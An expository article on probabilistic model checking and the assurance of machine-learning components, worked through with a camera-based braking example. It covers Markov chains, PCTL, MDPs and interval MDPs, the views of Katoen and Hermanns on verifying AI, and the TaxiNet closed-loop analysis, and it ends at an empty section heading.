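# Formal verification of probabilistic systems and the assurance of machine-learning components

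## Probabilistic models, verification and assurance

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement. In its oldest form, it gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a program can reach a forbidden state. This suits a railway interlocking better than a system whose sensors misread, whose messages get lost and whose parts wear out. Such a system can nearly always reach a forbidden state, so it is more useful to know how probable that is. Probabilistic model checking uses an algorithm that takes a mathematical model whose steps have probabilities and a property written in a formal language, and computes the probability that the model satisfies the property.

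The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s and checked programs that make random choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method's later spread to network protocols, computer security, cell biology and safety-critical engineering. Researchers have used it to compare two airbag designs against safety standards, to analyse pacemakers together with a probabilistic model of the heart, and to study the reliability of railways and satellites. Programs such as PRISM and Storm carry out the analysis, and one study of the Bluetooth protocol covered models with more than ten billion states. Safety engineers can compare the results with safety integrity levels, the grades in technical standards that set an acceptable probability or rate of failure.

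More of these systems now contain components that are trained rather than programmed, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images, or a driving policy. A model checker works on a model of the road and the network, not on the road itself or, usually, the network's millions of weights. Much of the argument over verifying such systems concerns where that model comes from and how closely it resembles the real system.

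### Markov chains

A Markov chain consists of states and arrows between them, and each arrow has a fixed, known probability. The system moves by following one of the arrows out of its current state, and the probabilities of those arrows add up to one. The past affects the next move only through the current state.

Suppose a car with an automatic brake has a camera that looks for an obstacle up to three times as the car approaches it. The car stops in time if any look succeeds and crashes if all three fail. Suppose also that each look misses with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. The chain then has five states: look 1, look 2, look 3, stopped and crash. From each look, it moves to "stopped" with probability 0.9 and to the next look or, from look 3, to "crash" with probability 0.1. Only one path ends in a crash, so the probability of a crash per approach is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

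Now suppose that one miss makes the next more likely. For example, fog that hides a dark obstacle from the camera in one frame is still there a fraction of a second later. Let a miss raise the probability of missing at the next look to 0.5. The states and arrows stay the same, and only the probabilities on the arrows out of look 2 and look 3 change. The crash probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 25 times the earlier figure. The model is still a Markov chain, because a car reaches look 2 only by missing at look 1, so the state itself records the miss. A Markov chain can therefore represent linked failures, provided that the modeller knows about the link.

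Test data can easily fail to show that the looks are linked. An engineer who measures only first looks finds a miss rate of 0.1 whether or not they are. Pooling all the looks in the linked case helps little. A thousand approaches produce about 1,150 looks and 175 misses, a rate of 0.15. Cubing that rate gives 0.0035 as the probability of three misses in a row, still seven times too low. To detect the link, the engineer has to calculate the miss rate separately for looks that follow a miss. A thousand approaches supply about a hundred such second looks, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1 from 0.5.

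### Writing the requirement in PCTL

A model checker needs the requirement in an exact form, and the usual language for it is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. The sentence "a crash occurs with probability at most 0.001" becomes

P≤0.001 [ F crash ]

In the formula, "crash" is a label that the modeller attaches to certain states. F stands for "finally", and "F crash" is true of any path that eventually passes through a crash state. The operator P≤0.001 requires the total probability of all such paths from the current state to be at most 0.001.

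The grammar has two layers, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) sets out in full. State formulas are true or false at a single state; they include labels, "and", "not" and the operator P with its threshold. Path formulas describe a whole run of the system and appear only inside the brackets of P. They come from three operators: "next", "until", and an "until" with a limit on the number of steps. F is shorthand, since "finally crash" means the same as "true until crash". The step limit lets an engineer write deadlines, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, give an example from car safety:

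trigger → P≥0.999 [ F≤20 deploy ]

In words, once the trigger has fired, the airbag deploys within 20 milliseconds with probability at least 0.999.

Checking a probability against a threshold gives a clear verdict, but the verdict can mislead. The braking system with independent looks has a crash probability of exactly 0.001, so it satisfies "at most 0.001" and violates "less than 0.001". In double-precision arithmetic, the product comes out as 0.0010000000000000002, so the system fails both tests. The system with linked misses has a crash probability 25 times the threshold, but the answer "false" doesn't show how large the failure is. Model checkers therefore also accept the query P=? [ F crash ] and return the probability itself.

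### Solving for the probability

Multiplying probabilities along a path works for the brake because only one path leads to the crash. Larger models have loops, which create infinitely many paths. *The Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape* (Katoen, 2016) describes the general method, which solves one equation for each state instead of searching through paths.

Write x(s) for the probability of eventually reaching a target state when the system starts in s. In a target state x is 1. In a state from which no path leads to the target, x is 0. For every other state,

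x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t), summed over all possible next states t,

where P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t. The chance of getting there from here is the average of the chances from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of moving to that state. For the brake with independent looks the equations are

x(look 3) = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1

x(look 2) = 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.01

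x(look 1) = 0.1 · 0.01 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.001

When misses are linked, the same three lines give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.025. The method also gives a value for every intermediate state, which is often useful. In the linked case, for example, a car that has missed once has a 0.25 probability of crashing.

Because the brake's chain has no loops, each equation can use the result of the one before. To illustrate a chain with loops, Katoen uses a procedure by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die with a fair coin. After an opening flip, two further flips have four equally likely results. Three of them each give a different number, and the fourth returns the procedure to its state after the opening flip. Let x be the probability of ending at a particular one of those numbers from that state. Then x = 1/4 + 1/4 · x, where the second term accounts for all the repeats, however many there are. This gives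 x = 1/3, and the opening flip halves it to 1/6, the correct probability for a fair die.

In general the equations have the form x = A·x + b. The matrix A holds the probabilities of moving between non-target states that can reach the target, and the vector b holds the probabilities of reaching the target from each of these states in one step. Katoen notes that the system has exactly one solution. The size of the system grows with the number of states, regardless of how many paths run through them.

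### Choices: Markov decision processes and policies

Both versions of the brake require the engineer to assign a probability to every influence, which is not always possible. For example, the sun may be low over the road at the first look, and the engineer may have no defensible figure for how often this happens, or may want a guarantee that does not depend on one.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models systems that involve both choice and chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling of the states. The transition function assigns a probability distribution over next states to each state and action available there, so a choice of action comes before each random step. The choice may represent a controller's decision, such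 as whether to brake or steer, or the behaviour of an unpredictable environment. A Markov chain is the special case with one action in every state.

A policy is a rule that settles every choice in an MDP. Its choices may depend on the whole history of the run or only on the current state, and a policy of the second kind is called memoryless or positional. Applying a policy to an MDP produces a Markov chain, in which each event has a single probability. Without a policy, an event such as a crash has a largest and a smallest probability across all possible policies.

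In the brake example, suppose the environment chooses at each look between ordinary light, with a miss probability of 0.1, and low sun, with 0.3. Given the light, the looks are independent. Two options at each of three looks make eight positional policies. The crash probability is 0.001 with ordinary light throughout, 0.003 for the three policies with one low-sun look, 0.009 for the three with two, and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 with low sun throughout.

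Listing every policy is hopeless for a model of any size, since the number doubles with each additional state of this kind. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, give the equation that avoids the listing. It is the equation for chains with a maximum in front:

x(s) = max over available actions a of Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

At look 3, the larger of 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.3. At look 2, the larger of 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, and the same step at look 1 gives 0.027. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum at each look gives 0.001. Value iteration, a standard solution method, sets all unknown values to zero and applies the equations repeatedly. It needs three rounds here, but in models with loops the values approach the answer gradually.

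The equation considers only the current state, but an environment that used memory or randomness could do no more damage. Baier and colleagues state the theorem that in every finite MDP some deterministic positional policy attains the maximum. The theorem covers questions about reaching a state eventually. With a deadline, the best policy may have to count the remaining steps, because it should take a slow, certain route when enough time remains and a quick gamble otherwise.

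PCTL formulas have the same syntax on an MDP but a stricter meaning. P≤0.001 [ F crash ] requires the bound to hold under every policy, so the checker compares the largest crash probability with the threshold. The brake fails this requirement because its largest crash probability is 0.027. Model checkers can also return the policy that produces this maximum, giving the engineer a specific case to address, which here is low sun at every look.

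The figures of 0.025 for linked misses and 0.027 for low sun are close only by coincidence. The first is a prediction that about one approach in forty ends in a crash, if that chain describes the car. The second is an upper bound over every pattern of light the model allows, so the true frequency could lie anywhere from 0.001 to 0.027. If low sun struck half of all looks at random, for example, it would be 0.008. All three calculations, including the original 0.001, are exact. Their results differ because they start from different models of the same car, and the arithmetic cannot show which model is right.

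In an MDP, a single maximum or minimum applies to all choices, so a controller and an environment in the same model would always both maximise or both minimise the same quantity. To model a conflict between them, a modeller assigns each state to one of two players. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) treats the resulting model, the stochastic game, as an MDP with an adversary.

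### Unknown probabilities: interval MDPs

The miss probability of 0.1 is usually an estimate from tests. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) notes that modellers often cannot determine exact transition probabilities, and that verification results are often highly sensitive to them.

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines each range by a lower and an upper bound. Any values within the ranges are allowed, provided the probabilities out of each state, under each action, add up to one. The worst case is modelled as a game in which the decision-maker chooses actions to get the best outcome and an imaginary opponent, called nature in the literature, chooses probabilities to make that outcome as bad as possible. The Bellman equation therefore contains an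 optimisation over probabilities inside the one over actions.

Suppose that tests place the brake's miss probability between 0.05 and 0.15 at each look. In PRISM's notation, the modeller writes [0.85, 0.95] for the successful look and [0.05, 0.15] for the miss. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the notation with the same two ranges. The worst case at each look takes a few lines of computation. Every outcome first receives its lower bound, which uses 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 of the probability. The remaining 0.10 goes to the most dangerous outcome until it reaches its upper bound, and any surplus goes to the next most dangerous. Here the miss receives all of it and rises to 0.15. The probability of missing on all three looks is therefore 0.15³ = 0.003375 in the worst case and 0.05³ = 0.000125 in the best, so an uncertainty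 of 50% either side of 0.10 at each look produces a 27-fold range in the result.

The same effect appears in a model whose numbers were not chosen to be tidy. Volk and colleagues analyse a cooperative children's game in which players throw a die to pick fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. The full model has about 22,500 states. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. When each face may have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of 1/6, the best policy wins with probability 0.7961 if the face probabilities are the most favourable to the players and 0.4315 if they are the least favourable. They observe that an error of 1/36 in the face probabilities matters much more than how well the players choose their fruit.

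Interval MDPs assume that the unknown probabilities can vary independently for every state and action. In reality, a single unknown number often governs many transitions, just as one camera makes all three looks. This does not matter for the brake, because the worst camera is worst at every look. In a model where the same defect hurts in one place and helps in another, however, the analysis can combine the worst behaviour of two different cameras. The bound remains valid for every real camera, but it may be much more pessimistic than necessary. Tracking the shared number is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. Suilen and colleagues report that, for one standard class of objectives, even evaluating a fixed policy becomes NP-hard when states may depend on each other freely, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it.

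### Randomness and ignorance

Transition probabilities describe aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself. The width of an interval describes epistemic uncertainty about those probabilities, which is ignorance that more data or study could reduce. Badings and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force but never reaches exactly the same speed, because of many small effects beyond anyone's control. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a car whose mass is fixed but known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms; weighing the car would determine it. The open choices of an MDP differ from both kinds of uncertainty because the modeller assigns them no likelihood.

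Confusing the two kinds produces wrong numbers. Suppose a supplier makes cameras on two production lines, one with a miss rate of 0.05 and the other with 0.15, and the engineer does not know which line equipped a particular fleet. Averaging the rates gives 0.1, and hence the familiar crash probability of 0.001. But no camera in the fleet has that miss rate. Either every car has a crash probability of 0.000125, or every car has one of 0.003375. If the two lines are equally likely, the average of these probabilities is 0.00175, which is higher than the 0.001 calculated from the average miss rate. The engineer could find out which of the two values applies by checking the serial numbers.

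Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on what the modeller is describing. A regulator who considers a car drawn at random from all those on the road, with cameras from both production lines, may reasonably treat the line a camera came from as one more random event. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin flip, which would normally be called random but contains both kinds of uncertainty if the coin's bias is unknown. In safety work, the practical difference is that ignorance can be addressed by measurement, whereas randomness calls for a better camera or a fourth look.

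### Proof, confidence and assurance

A proof deduces a conclusion from a model. For example, it can prove that the crash probability is 0.001 in the chain with independent looks. No road test could refute this result, because it describes the chain and not a road. Baier and colleagues likewise state the guarantee in terms of the model. When the check succeeds, the model satisfies the property within the stated bound, however the open choices turn out. Proof adds coverage to testing because it includes every path and policy of the model, even combinations that no test driver would meet in a lifetime.

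Statistical confidence comes from reasoning from samples back to the process that produced them. If the camera missed 100 obstacles in 1,000 first looks, a standard procedure at the 95% confidence level places the miss rate between about 0.08 and 0.12. The 95% describes the procedure. If many teams collected fresh samples and applied it, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, but no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate, or that the car is safe.

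Statistical model checking simulates many runs of a model and estimates the probability from them, with a stated error and confidence, instead of solving the equations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that this works best on models without open choices and for properties over a limited time. Rare events need a great many runs. Ten thousand simulated approaches with independent looks would produce about ten crashes, but the count could easily be five or fifteen. The result is an estimate, whereas solving the equations would give the exact value, and any fault in the model also affects the estimate.

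Proof can be combined with statistical confidence. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops algorithms for interval MDPs and derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals obtained from a finite sample. For the brake, if the looks are independent, the measured range of 0.08 to 0.12 implies a crash probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0017. This deduction is certain, and the 95% confidence applies to the measured range. The evidence neither establishes nor refutes that the brake meets the requirement of 0.001, and more test looks would narrow the range. But neither the proof nor the confidence level supports the assumption that the looks are independent. If that assumption is false, the crash probability could be 0.025, and testing more first looks would not reveal it.

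Assurance is justified belief that a real system is safe enough for a stated use. Proofs and samples contribute to it, but they are not enough. The test images must resemble the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. A miss rate measured on dry summer roads, for example, does not support a claim about snow. The brakes must stop the car quickly enough for the model's "stopped" state to be accurate, and the software in the car must be the version that the engineers measured. Someone must also justify the safety target. If each of 100,000 cars meets ten such obstacles a year, a crash probability of 0.001 per approach means about a thousand crashes a year. People must decide whether that is acceptable, and they might compare it with the record of human drivers or with what a fourth look would require. Engineers usually set out these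 arguments and the evidence for them in a document called a safety case.

### Components without a complete specification

Verification compares a system with a specification, which engineers can often write for conventional software. For example, an airbag must deploy within 20 milliseconds of the trigger. A sorting routine must return the same items in ascending order, a specification that covers every possible input.

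A perception component, a learned part that turns sensor data such as images into estimates for a controller, is harder to specify. It should report an obstacle exactly when the image shows one, but nobody has a formula that separates the arrays of pixels containing a pedestrian in the rain from those containing a shadow of the same shape. Developers train a network because they cannot write this rule down. They rely instead on a large set of labelled images, which fixes the right answer only for those images. Some images have no clear right answer even for a person.

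Engineers can write partial specifications for an image-classifying network. For example, they can require that a slight change in brightness never alter the network's classification of a given image, and an algorithm can sometimes prove this for networks of moderate size. The proof does not show that the classification is correct, so a network that consistently failed to detect pedestrians would pass. A trained policy that acts on a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, is easier to specify because its inputs have a plain physical meaning, and it may be possible to specify its task completely.

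A requirement on the whole car is easy to write, even when no one can write one for the network inside it. P≤0.001 [ F crash ] refers to a physical event that any witness could recognise. This makes it attractive to analyse the closed loop, the whole cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and the physical response. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point to a framework by Calinescu and others that carries the uncertainty of deep-learning perception into the verification of the complete system, with applications to mobile robots and to a system that monitors a driver's attention. Such an analysis uses measured error rates in place of the missing specification. In the braking example, the network appears in the chain only as the number 0.1, which holds for the roads, weather and obstacles on which someone measured it.

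## What Katoen and Hermanns argue

Joost-Pieter Katoen, of RWTH Aachen University and the University of Twente, and Holger Hermanns, of Saarland University, are computer scientists who helped develop probabilistic model checking. Their joint papers prove results about Markov models. They have given their views on AI mostly in interviews, where they also describe their aims.

### Correctness and performance from one model

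Engineers traditionally used one model to study whether a system was correct and another to study how fast or reliable it was. Katoen and Hermanns, with Christel Baier and Boudewijn Haverkort, explain the drawback in *Performance Evaluation and Model Checking Join Forces* (2010). Their example is TCP, the protocol that delivers internet data reliably and in order. A performance model of TCP includes timers and retransmissions but typically omits the sequence numbers that keep packets in order. It gives an average delay but doesn't show whether the packets arrive correctly. Engineers can use a correctness model to prove that every packet eventually arrives, but not how soon. They can't just combine the two results, because the models may be largely unrelated.

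The same four authors had supplied much of the mathematics for a single model in *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003). In a continuous-time Markov chain, the system stays in each state for a random length of time, and its chance of leaving in the next second does not depend on how long it has been there. The paper extends continuous stochastic logic (CSL), which resembles PCTL but expresses deadlines in real time, so that it can also express the long-run fraction of time a system spends in a state.

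Suppose the camera in the automatic brake fails on average once per 1,000 hours of operation and takes an hour on average to restart. An engineer might write two requirements:

S≤0.001 [ down ]

P≤0.005 [ F≤10 down ]

The first requirement is that the camera be down for at most 0.1% of the time in the long run. The second is that the probability of a failure within ten hours be at most 0.005. In the long run, the camera fails as often as it restarts, so the fraction of time u that it is down satisfies 0.001 · (1 − u) = 1 · u. This gives u ≈ 0.000999, which meets the first requirement. The probability of a failure within ten hours is 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995, which violates the second.

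The 2003 paper reduces long-run questions, and questions without a deadline, to linear equations. Deadlines at first lead to integral equations, which are harder to solve, but the authors show how to avoid them. The algorithm changes the chain so that the system can never leave the target state. The probability of having reached "down" within ten hours then equals the probability of being in "down" at hour ten. A standard technique called uniformization computes this second probability. It uses an imaginary clock that ticks at random moments, at least as often on average as the system leaves its fastest-changing state. At each tick the system takes one step of an ordinary Markov chain, which may leave it where it is. The answer is

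Σ (probability of k ticks by the deadline) · (probability of being in the target after k steps), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The camera's clock can tick once per 1,000 hours on average, and the camera fails at the first tick. The probability of no tick in ten hours is e^(−0.01), which gives the figure above.

By 2010, the authors could point to a practical advantage of model checking. It uses one general procedure for every property the logic can express, whereas performance analysts had often devised a new algorithm for each new quantity. The procedure's running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and, in the worst case, with roughly the square or cube of the number of states.

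Model checking also forces engineers to state assumptions that they might otherwise overlook. The 2010 article gives the example of a website that sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. This rule does not specify which server to use when two queues tie for shortest. Some performance tools resolve such ties by assigning probabilities, so their results depend on an assumption that the real software may not satisfy. Modelling the website as a Markov decision process avoids that assumption.

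The case studies in the article include wireless networks, biological reactions and a protocol that connected devices use to elect a leader. Model checking confirmed a conjecture that the devices elect a leader faster with a biased coin than with a fair one. None of the cases contains a learned component. The cases show what model checking can do when an engineer already has a suitable Markov model, but not how to obtain one for a neural network.

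### Storm and Modest

Katoen's group played a central part in developing Storm, a model checker released as open-source software in 2017. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes how Storm analyses Markov chains and decision processes in both discrete and continuous time. It computes probabilities and expected values, such as the average energy a system uses before it reaches its goal. Engineers can also supply fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Volk and colleagues describe how researchers now embed Storm in larger programs, for instance to extract the best policy and use further queries about it to refine the model.

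Modest places more emphasis on physical processes and timing. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), its models combine random events and open choices with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed. Arnd Hartmanns and Hermanns presented the Modest Toolset in 2014, a year after publishing a framework for such models with Ernst Moritz Hahn and Katoen. The toolset contains several analysis programs for different special cases. Storm can read JANI, a modelling language that the developers of Modest and other tools designed together.

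*The Quest for Quantifiable Quality*, a set of talk slides by Hermanns, shows how to turn an engineer's own design into a probabilistic model. The engineer draws the system in Statemate, a commercial design tool, and adds possible failures with probability distributions for when they occur. Software converts the design and its failures into a continuous-time Markov decision process and computes the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state within a time limit. Hermanns applied the method to a line of trains under the European train control system to calculate how likely a train was to have to brake within 180 seconds. He described the chain of programs as a prototype that was hard to use.

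None of Storm's input languages describes a neural network directly. To analyse a car that uses a neural network to process camera images, an engineer must first represent the network's behaviour as probabilities, such as the miss rate in the braking example, or as open choices.

### What they want from AI systems

Barbara Steffen interviewed Katoen and Hermanns at AISoLA, an interdisciplinary AI conference, before the EU's AI Act took effect. In *Let’s Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen), Katoen says he is not an AI expert but strongly believes formal verification can be used to analyse AI systems. He is most concerned with learned components in robots, cars and satellites. His research deals mainly with uncertainty, which he illustrates with a robot that must leave a labyrinth without hitting other robots.

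Katoen also wants a neural network's output to come with a justification, such as a certificate that a user can easily check. Some outputs are easier to certify than others. A program can check a computed probability against the model's equations, but there are no such equations for a camera network's report that the road is clear. A certificate for that report could establish only a partial property, such as that the report stays the same when the brightness changes slightly. Katoen does not say in the interview which kind of certificate he has in mind.

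Katoen argues that trust requires treating people fairly as well as producing correct output. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities used software to identify people suspected of misusing the benefits system. The software discriminated especially against ethnic minorities, and some politicians resigned over the scandal.

In *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (Hermanns and Steffen), Hermanns warns that learned systems are extremely good at optimising for the average case, and he wants strict rules wherever that would put some people at a disadvantage. Suppose a camera network misses 0.5% of pedestrians who walk and 10.5% of those who use wheelchairs. If wheelchair users make up 5% of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 1%, which hides the much higher risk to them.

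Model checking can hide this risk too. A Markov chain that draws each pedestrian at random from the whole population gives a miss probability of 0.01, while a Markov decision process that leaves the type of pedestrian open gives a maximum of 0.105. The second analysis protects wheelchair users better, but only because the engineer thought to include them as a separate group and had data on them.

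Hermanns prefers to speak of trustworthiness, which he treats as a sign that trust is justified. People may trust an app because a celebrity endorses it. He also cites psychological studies in which explanations did not necessarily increase trust. Since about 2016 he has worked on what he calls perspicuity, or how well people can understand complex systems. One project studies how to design systems that are explainable from the start. It has 50 to 60 researchers and receives about three million euros a year from the German Research Foundation.

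Hermanns's main example of an opaque system is the engine software in the diesel emissions scandal, which involved no AI. Car manufacturers added functions that worked against the interests of customers and the public, and the software's complexity helped hide those functions. Hermanns says that the German authority responsible for investigating could measure exhaust emissions but knew little about software analysis. He therefore wants people to have a right to inspect the software in the things they own.

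Hermanns also wants owners to be able to change their devices' software safely. The owner of an electric bicycle might reprogram the charger to stop at 70% to make the battery last longer, but a mistake could overheat the battery and start a fire. Hermanns proposes that the owner submit the changed code to a verification program, which would prove that it stays within the relevant safety limits. He says the research questions are still wide open. The proposal is plausible for a charger because engineers can write down limits on charge and temperature. Access to the code would help less with a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, since reading its millions of weights does not reveal which pedestrians it will miss.

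For high-risk AI systems, Hermanns relies on human oversight, which the AI Act requires. His example is software that screens university applicants. Current technology can hardly guarantee that such software does not discriminate, so a trained person oversees it and takes over responsibility. Existing liability and insurance rules can then apply. He acknowledges that researchers still have to work out how the system should inform this person and when the person is really responsible. Overseeing individual decisions is more practical in university admissions than in emergency braking, where a person may have less than a second to intervene.

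Katoen and Hermanns both support regulation, but they worry about somewhat different failures. Katoen concentrates on systems that behave dangerously because they cannot be certain about their surroundings, and his remedy is mainly technical. Hermanns also considers manufacturers who deliberately build in harmful behaviour. If such a manufacturer supplied a model that left out that behaviour, a proof about the model would offer little protection, which is a strong reason for independent inspection.

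They also expected limited progress in AI. Katoen rated AI's future capabilities at 4 or 5 and Hermanns at 2 or 3, on a scale where 1 represents systems such as ChatGPT and 10 represents systems that surpass human abilities. Their case for verification does not depend on these forecasts, since a more capable system can also cause harm and may be harder to check.

### Katoen's objection to simulation

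In 2018, Katoen received a European Research Council grant to develop verification methods for probabilistic programs, which make random choices or work with uncertain data. A University of Twente news item reports his view that simulation will not work well enough for such software, because it is unclear when to stop simulating and simulations cannot guarantee correct operation, especially under extreme conditions.

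Statistical model checking has an answer to the first point. To estimate a probability to within ε at confidence level 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For an error of at most 0.01 at the 95% level, this gives 18,445 runs, however many states the model has. Katoen knows this branch of the field well. He was one of two supervisors of Zapreev (2008), a doctoral thesis that developed simulation-based procedures for checking Markov chains. Storm itself did not support statistical model checking as of 2020, according to Hensel and colleagues.

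His second point is stronger. An error of 0.01 is useless for the brake, whose crash probability should be at most 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises the number of runs in the formula to about 184 million. To show at the 95% level that a failure has a probability below one in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion runs without a failure. Techniques for rare events can reduce the number of runs needed, but they work best when the engineer already knows roughly how the failures arise.

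Open choices are a further difficulty for simulation, because a simulator needs a policy to settle them before it can produce a run. For example, simulating the brake only in ordinary light would never reveal the worst case, which is low sun at every look. Exact analysis finds that case, but only because the model includes low sun, so neither method protects against extreme conditions that the engineer has left out.

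Simulation also generally needs less memory, which Katoen's objection does not address. Exact methods generally have to represent all the relevant states and may run out of memory, whereas a simulator needs to store only the current one. This makes simulation attractive for trained policies, and Hermanns later helped develop deep statistical model checking, which tests a neural network on simulated runs. Katoen's objection is a good reason to use exact analysis when the model is small enough, but it does not show that simulation with statistical bounds is unsound.

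### Writing the specification and modelling the environment

Either method needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) examine why learned components make all three hard to obtain. They identify five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building algorithms that are efficient enough, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

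They recommend specifying the whole system first, for example by requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers still need a specification of the network to test it separately, and Seshia and colleagues suggest that an approximate one, inferred from examples of behaviour, could be enough. But a specification inferred from the network's own behaviour may include the network's mistakes.

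A network that continues to learn in use creates another problem, because a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Engineers must either account for changes in advance or repeat the verification as they occur.

The environment may be the hardest part to model. In rush-hour traffic, an engineer may be unable to list all the features that matter. Formal verification usually handles this by allowing the environment more behaviour than it really has. For a car, this can make the result useless, because if the model lets any neighbouring vehicle swerve at any moment, the checker will find a crash for almost every driving policy. Restricting the other vehicles to realistic behaviour requires data about drivers, and the probabilities estimated from that data are uncertain. Seshia and colleagues propose representing that uncertainty in the model, using a formalism related to the interval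 MDP.

They also propose that engineers identify assumptions about the environment sufficient for the proof, and that the car monitor these assumptions as it drives. Their early work showed that this is feasible in simple cases. Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. A car can measure its own speed and detect rain, and can slow down when either goes beyond the range that the proof covers. Monitoring the assumption that its camera's misses are independent would be much harder, because a car that has missed an obstacle usually cannot detect the miss.

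## An aircraft that taxies by camera

The miss rates in the braking example were invented, but researchers have measured such rates on a real network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from the image, and a controller steers. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled this loop as a Markov chain and computed how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

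### From images to a Markov chain

TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. On the test images, the average errors were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. The project's industrial partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

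A Markov chain of the kind that PRISM checks needs a finite set of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divided the position into five bands (far left, near left, centre, near right and far right) and the heading into three (left, straight and right). They sorted TaxiNet's numerical outputs into the same bands, so that each estimate was either right or wrong. They then ran 11,108 labelled images through the network and counted the results in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true state and one column for each estimate. The matrix for heading is:

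| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a transition probability. For example, 211 of the 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right produced the estimate "left", so the chain makes that error with probability 211/1,972 = 0.107. In general,

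α(s, e) = (images of state s with estimate e) / (all images of state s).

These rates replace both the camera and the network. The size of the chain therefore does not depend on how many weights the network has, and building the chain requires only the network's outputs.

In each cycle, the chain draws a position estimate and a heading estimate at random from the rows for the aircraft's true state. The rest of the loop follows fixed rules. The controller looks up the two estimates in a table and goes straight, turns left or turns right, and a simple model of the aircraft then gives the next state. If the aircraft is in the centre band, pointing right, but the network estimates "centre" and "left", the controller turns it further right, past the 35-degree limit.

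### What the chain predicts

The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The published rates imply that, over three moves, it has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far.

Nearly all of the 0.9% comes from one sequence. With probability 0.266, the controller turns a perfectly placed aircraft to the right, usually because the network has estimated that the aircraft is pointing left. The aircraft is now near right and pointing right, and with probability 0.199 the controller goes straight instead of turning back. The aircraft moves to the far right, where the controller again goes straight with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The product of the three probabilities is 0.0091.

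Solving the chain's linear equations for a longer journey gives an average of about 46 moves before the aircraft breaks one of the two limits. This figure is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because the model leaves out speed, so a move corresponds to no particular distance, and a single turn carries a centred aircraft straight into the next band, where a real controller could make a smaller correction. The result is more useful for finding the network's weaknesses. TaxiNet recognises 96% of left headings but only 52% of right headings, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the camera's position. They also say that the network does not confuse the two sides of the centre line. This is nearly true for position, where it confused them in eight images, but the heading matrix contains the 211 images described above.

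To account for the limited number of images, they used a program called FACT, which treats each transition probability as an unknown and derives a formula for the probability of failure in terms of them. It then uses the image counts to find how low and how high that probability could be at a chosen confidence level. They computed intervals at levels from 95% to 99%, but only for three moves, because the computations for longer journeys exceeded a two-hour limit. PRISM, which treated the measured rates as exact, analysed a journey about ten times as long in under a tenth of a second.

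FACT was also too slow unless they left out every error that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images of an aircraft at the far left produced the estimate "right", so the chain gives that error a probability of zero. With so few images, we can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.75%, and the error could make the controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway. In one smaller calculation, they found that including the unseen errors made very little difference. They suggest that analysing the network itself might prove some of these errors impossible.

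### Rejecting doubtful images

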